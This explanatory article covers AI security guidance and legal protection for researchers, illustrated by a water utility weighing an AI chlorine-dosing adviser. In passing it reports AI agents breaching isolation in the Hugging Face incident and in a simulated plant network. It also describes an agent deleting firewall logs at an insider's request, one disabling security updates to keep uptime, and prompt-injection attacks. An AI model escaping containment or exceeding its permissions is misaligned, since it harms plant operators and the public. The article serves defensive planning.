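People who look for these weaknesses can face legal penalties. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes unauthorised access to computers, and copyright law restricts breaking digital locks. Developers can also suspend the accounts of researchers who break their terms of service. A 2024 study described in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading AI developers fully protected outside researchers.

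New state laws on AI haven't removed that risk. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review published by the advocacy project disclose.io in August 2026, covers bills in seven states. Four of the bills have become law, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything, but they also lack a safe harbour for researchers who use a frontier model to test systems with the owner's permission.

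The review's main concern is an indirect effect. Most of the bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives them another reason to refuse requests that could come from a tester or an attacker. The review calls this an inference and notes that AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills. The laws' thresholds for catastrophic risk are also far above any harm an authorised test would cause.

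When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on commercial models blocked its first attempts to analyse the evidence, so its team used an open-weight model on its own machines.

Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is the best of the four, according to the review, because it covers only access without the owner's permission or beyond what the owner permitted. Disclose.io wants other states to copy it and add a clause saying that nothing in their laws requires developers to refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems the user may test. Such a clause would have few drawbacks. Developers could still refuse, but they could no longer cite the law as the reason.

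### What a safe harbour covers

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard version for AI research that any organisation can adopt.

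Federal protection for good-faith security researchers is limited. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against them, but according to the review, this policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne has also asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Copyright law has an exemption for security research, but it must be renewed every three years and is no defence under the CFAA.

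A company's safe harbour protects a researcher only from that company, according to HackerOne's *Safe harbor*. A researcher who wants to test the water utility's assistant might have the model developer's permission but still need permission from the assistant's maker and the utility. Even with all three, sending a hostile message to a live plant could change a pump's speed, so the researcher should test a copy of the assistant that isn't connected to any equipment.

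## What does current guidance tell AI developers and infrastructure operators to do?

A water utility that buys an AI model can limit what the model can do to its pumps, even though it can't remove the model's weaknesses. Much of the current guidance on AI security consists of limits like this, some for developers and some for operators. The guidance is advice and voluntary standards, so it binds a company only if a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it.

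### What developers should build in

Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, and later documents often start from it. According to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations put their names to it. Contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The guidelines make the provider of an AI component responsible for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because customers usually can't see how the component works. If the provider can't remove a risk, it should tell customers what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely. This warning matters most for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

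Access limits give each person and program only the permissions they need. For example, a model that summarises maintenance reports doesn't need to send email, and without that permission, a hidden instruction to send one will fail.

Supply-chain checks cover the parts that developers get from others, such as open-weight models, training data and code libraries. The guidelines advise developers to treat a downloaded model as untrusted code, because opening the file may run a hidden program. Developers should scan the file and open it on a machine isolated from important systems. A developer that supplies a model to others can publish its hash. Buyers can compare this with the hash of their own copy to detect changes to the file, although a match doesn't prove that the original was free of malicious code.

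Logging lets investigators work out whether a bad recommendation came from an attack, an update or a faulty sensor. Isolation keeps one failure from spreading. For instance, if a developer trains its models on separate machines from those that run its customer-facing service, someone who breaks into the service can't also alter the training data.

### A European standard and two American drafts

The European standards body ETSI has turned this kind of advice into requirements. It adopted the standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The standard, which ETSI (2026) announced in January, sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on the 2023 guidelines and the UK Government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*.

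European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. That doesn't oblige companies to follow it, and Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no associated directive or regulation. The standard could still spread through contracts, because a company that follows it should make sure its outside suppliers do too.

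The standard is most useful for dividing the work between developers and system operators. A "developer" creates or adapts the model or system, and a "system operator" installs and maintains it. The system operator could be the water utility itself or a contractor it hires. The table shows some of the duties ETSI gives each.

| Task | Developer | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that nobody can fix | Tell the system operator | Plan for them and tell the staff who use the system |
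| Testing | Test before release and share the findings | Test before installing, with the developer's help |
| Updates | Supply patches; retest after a major update | Pass on patches; tell staff before the model changes |
| Records | Keep an audit trail of models, data and prompts | Log what the system and its users do |
| Recovery | Write and test incident and recovery plans | Do the same, and be able to restore a version known to be good |

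NIST has not finished its equivalent guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. NIST describes its three aims as securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the profile extends NIST's general cybersecurity framework, which is voluntary. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September executive order told federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence".

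NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned sets of controls, or overlays, including separate ones for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. By late October the agency had posted a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft of any complete overlay, so American utilities did not yet have detailed federal controls for AI agents. According to AlgeriaTech, NIST also released a concept note in April for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

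Industry has helped shape these documents. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations, many of them companies, and its standard cites security frameworks from Google, Amazon and Cisco. Government agencies refer operators to two catalogues of attacks on AI, one from OWASP, a software security project, and one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. But they warn that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's catalogue focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks that work only on agents.

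### What operators should do

The main guidance for plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, an advisory document that nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check whether the plant needs it, set up management and testing for it, and keep people in charge with a way to carry on when the AI fails.

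According to the agencies, models that predict a number from sensor readings, such as the hours until a bearing fails, are already used on the plant floor. They say large language models typically belong on the business network, working on data exported from the plant, and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems.

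One of their examples shows why. An organisation uses an agent to install security patches on all its devices, and the agent has permission to change almost any file. An insider who isn't on the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider's don't. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

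Several of the recommended controls would have stopped the insider. The system could check who is asking each time the agent acts, not only at start-up. The agent could lack permission to alter logs, and any request to delete them could require a person's approval. The agencies add that people must decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent making that choice could decide that none do.

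The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before taking a moderate-stakes action, and requiring a human to agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement is a weaker safeguard if the agents run on the same model, because a hidden prompt that works on one will usually work on the others. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to set clear approval points for riskier activities.

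### A water utility considers an AI adviser

CISA and its partners work through the example of maintaining an industrial generator. A water utility that wants an AI system to recommend its chlorine dose can follow the same steps.

An operator should start by writing down the problem and a target, before it looks at any product. The fictional company in the generator example wants to predict failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The water utility might aim to use 10% less chlorine with no reading outside the safe range. The operator should then ask whether established equipment could do the job. At the water utility, for example, a conventional controller can already raise the chlorine dose when more water flows and correct it using a chlorine sensor.

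For a small utility, the process may well end there. A plant that spends $60,000 a year on chemicals would save $6,000, which pays for 120 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. That is a little over two hours a week for testing, monitoring and training, not counting the price of the product.

Suppose that a larger utility goes ahead and chooses a predictive model. The operator's main influence over the developer comes before it signs the contract. CISA and its partners recommend asking the vendor to:

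- describe every AI feature in the product, and list its software components and where the model runs;
- tell the utility if it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice;
- agree how it may use plant data, including whether it may train models on them;
- say whether the product can run on the utility's own premises, without a constant internet connection;
- let the utility switch the AI features off.

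The duty to warn about bad advice fills a gap in ordinary vulnerability disclosure. A model that recommends too little chlorine after heavy rain may have no software flaw, so nobody would give the problem a CVE ID. But the water plant's operators need to know about it as urgently as they would about a flaw that an attacker could use.

A town utility has little power to dictate terms to a large vendor. The 2023 guidelines would protect it better, because they put the duty on the provider whether or not the customer asks, but they are voluntary too. Utilities could gain bargaining power by agreeing on standard contract clauses and refusing to buy without them.

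### Sending data out without letting commands in

The adviser needs readings of flow, water quality and chlorine. CISA and its partners prefer a design in which the plant sends these readings out and no outside system keeps a lasting connection into the plant. The plant's data server sends a copy of the readings every few minutes to a machine on the office network, where the adviser runs. An operator reads the recommendation on a separate screen and enters the new dose by hand.

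A firewall can enforce the one-way rule, but firewalls are software and have flaws, like the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. A data diode enforces the rule physically. Since the agencies wrote their advice, a later version of Mythos Preview has crossed from the office part of a simulated network to the industrial part, which strengthens the case for a data diode.

Even a perfect data diode stops only commands, so an attacker who controls the adviser can still show the operator a false recommendation, and the operator may carry it out.

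The plant therefore needs limits that don't depend on the AI. Suppose the normal dose is 2 milligrams per litre. Engineers could set the ordinary controller to reject any dose below 1.5 or above 2.5, and any change of more than 0.1 in an hour. If staff test the water by hand every four hours, bad advice from the AI can move the dose by at most 0.4 between tests. The same limits would catch an operator's typing error.

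### Testing, and keeping the operator awake

The agencies advise operators to test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and finally at the working plant. There, the utility could run the adviser for a while without staff acting on its recommendations, and compare those recommendations with what the staff did.

The length of this trial matters because a model often fails in conditions that were rare in its training data. If a storm muddies the river three times a year on average, a one-month trial has a 22% chance of including such a storm, compared with 95% for a year-long trial.

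Human approval also has to work in practice. If an adviser makes a recommendation every 15 minutes, the operator has to approve 96 a day and will soon do so without thinking. It would be better to ask for approval only when the recommended dose differs noticeably from the current one.

Alarms have a similar problem, and CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the adviser checks for trouble every 15 minutes, and ten of those checks in a year coincide with a real problem. If it detects nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, staff will get about 350 false alarms and nine real ones, so only about one alarm in 40 will be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3,900 checks.

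ETSI's standard requires companies that rely on human oversight to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. A utility could also test the oversight itself by occasionally showing operators a wrong recommendation on a training system and counting how many notice.

### When the adviser fails

One morning, dirt on the chlorine sensor makes it read too high, so the adviser recommends cutting the chlorine dose from 2 to 1.4. The controller rejects the change, so the operator tests a sample by hand and finds that the chlorine level is normal.

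The operator switches the adviser off and sets the dose by hand until a technician has cleaned the sensor. The conventional controller isn't a suitable fallback because it uses the same dirty sensor and would make the same mistake. A fallback is useful only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed, so the utility should check for shared parts when it writes its response plan.

Manual control also depends on staff knowing how to do it, and CISA and its partners warn that those who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. The utility could switch the adviser off for one shift a month and have each operator set the dose by hand in turn.

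Next, the utility must find out whether the false reading was an accident. Its logs should show the time of each reading, the recommendation that followed and who changed the dose. If the logged reading differs from the one stored in the sensor, somebody may have altered the data on the way. The utility would then treat the event as an attack, restore a known-good version of the adviser and tell the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem. The agencies advise operators to cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary AI failures in their response plans, since staff may not know at first which has occurred.

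### Fast patching against a stable plant

ETSI's standard tells developers to supply security patches and system operators to pass them on. But it also tells developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again. Plant engineers have even more reason to test, because a new version may recommend different doses. If the vendor releases a major update every three months and the utility takes six weeks to test each one, then for nearly half the year the utility will be running a version the vendor has already replaced.

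The problem is worse when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can change it suddenly. ETSI suggests letting customers choose which version they use. A utility could then stay on the version it has tested, but it would also keep any weakness that the update fixed.

An AI system that only makes recommendations largely avoids this conflict. If a serious flaw appears, the utility can switch the system off that day, test the patch for as long as it needs, and keep dosing the water with the conventional controller. A plant that lets AI control the dose directly would have to choose between a flawed model and an untested one, unless it had kept its old controls working. This is a good reason to keep AI out of direct control even if its recommendations are excellent.

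An agent can also settle the conflict wrongly by itself. The six agencies' guidance on agents describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart.

### Detailed logs against confidentiality

The agent guidance recommends recording prompts, tool calls and the agent's memory, reasoning and actions. The 2023 guidelines tell developers to treat logs as sensitive data. A dosing adviser's logs would show how the plant reacts to each change in the water, and an agent's logs might also contain network diagrams or passwords. CISA and its partners single out engineering data, such as network diagrams and lists of equipment, because such data stays useful to attackers for years.

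More logging doesn't always help investigators. An agent that does 500 tasks a day and writes two megabytes of text for each would produce a gigabyte a day, or roughly 170 million words. The agencies concede that much of this material is repetitive and that it is hard to find anything important in it.

The utility could keep the short record of readings, recommendations and approvals for years, and delete the agent's full working after a few weeks unless there has been an incident. It would lose some evidence about intruders who stay hidden for months, so it should also keep the record of logins and permission changes. If the vendor needs data to investigate a fault, the utility can send the relevant hour instead of giving the vendor access to the whole archive.

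### Vendor access against isolation

A vendor with remote access to the plant can fix faults quickly and notice when the model's accuracy declines. However, CISA and its partners warn that a new outside connection gives attackers another way in, and that some equipment with built-in AI does not work without the internet. They recommend routing any new connection through the plant's existing controlled entry points.

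The vendor can do much of its monitoring with data the plant sends out. For repairs, the utility can open a connection when it needs one, watch what the technician does and then close the connection. Twelve two-hour sessions a year would leave the plant open for 24 hours, compared with 8,760 for a permanent connection. An attacker with a stolen password would usually find the connection closed, although one who had taken over the technician's computer could wait for the next session.

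Installing updates by hand keeps the plant even more isolated, but someone has to carry the files in and check them first. At a utility with one part-time engineer, updates may pile up. Such a utility might be safer with supervised remote access than with complete isolation and two-year-old software.

### Human approval against fast defence

CISA and its partners mentioned autonomous defence of office and plant networks as a possible use of AI on business networks. Five months later, CISA and several of the same agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to require human approval for steps such as system resets. An agent defending a network against an intruder would often have to take such steps.

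If an intrusion starts at 2 a.m. and the utility's only engineer wakes at 6 a.m., waiting for approval gives the attacker four hours. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about four times that long to break into AISI's hardened test network.

People can approve some of the agent's actions in advance. The agent guidance recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Disconnecting the office network from the plant is easy to reverse if the plant can run without the office network. The utility could test this during a planned shutdown and then let the agent disconnect the networks at any hour. The agent would still need the engineer's approval to change the chlorine dose or restart a controller.

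### Is anyone following the advice?

The OT principles, the agent guidance and the ETSI standard give no figures on how many organisations follow them or how many attacks they have prevented. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the OT principles on to utilities a day after publication. This shows that the advice reached the water sector, but not that any plant changed its design. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells organisations to anticipate growing compliance expectations for agents and to keep records of how they reduce the risks. Some companies may follow the advice even though no law requires it, because they fear having to explain themselves later.

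Organisations already seem to be using AI agents for riskier tasks than current guidance recommends. The agencies that recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks also write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

OpenAI's isolation failed in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, even though the company had contributed to the 2023 guidelines. One failure doesn't show whether isolation usually works, but a utility with far fewer engineers than OpenAI shouldn't assume that its own isolation works until somebody has tried to get through it.
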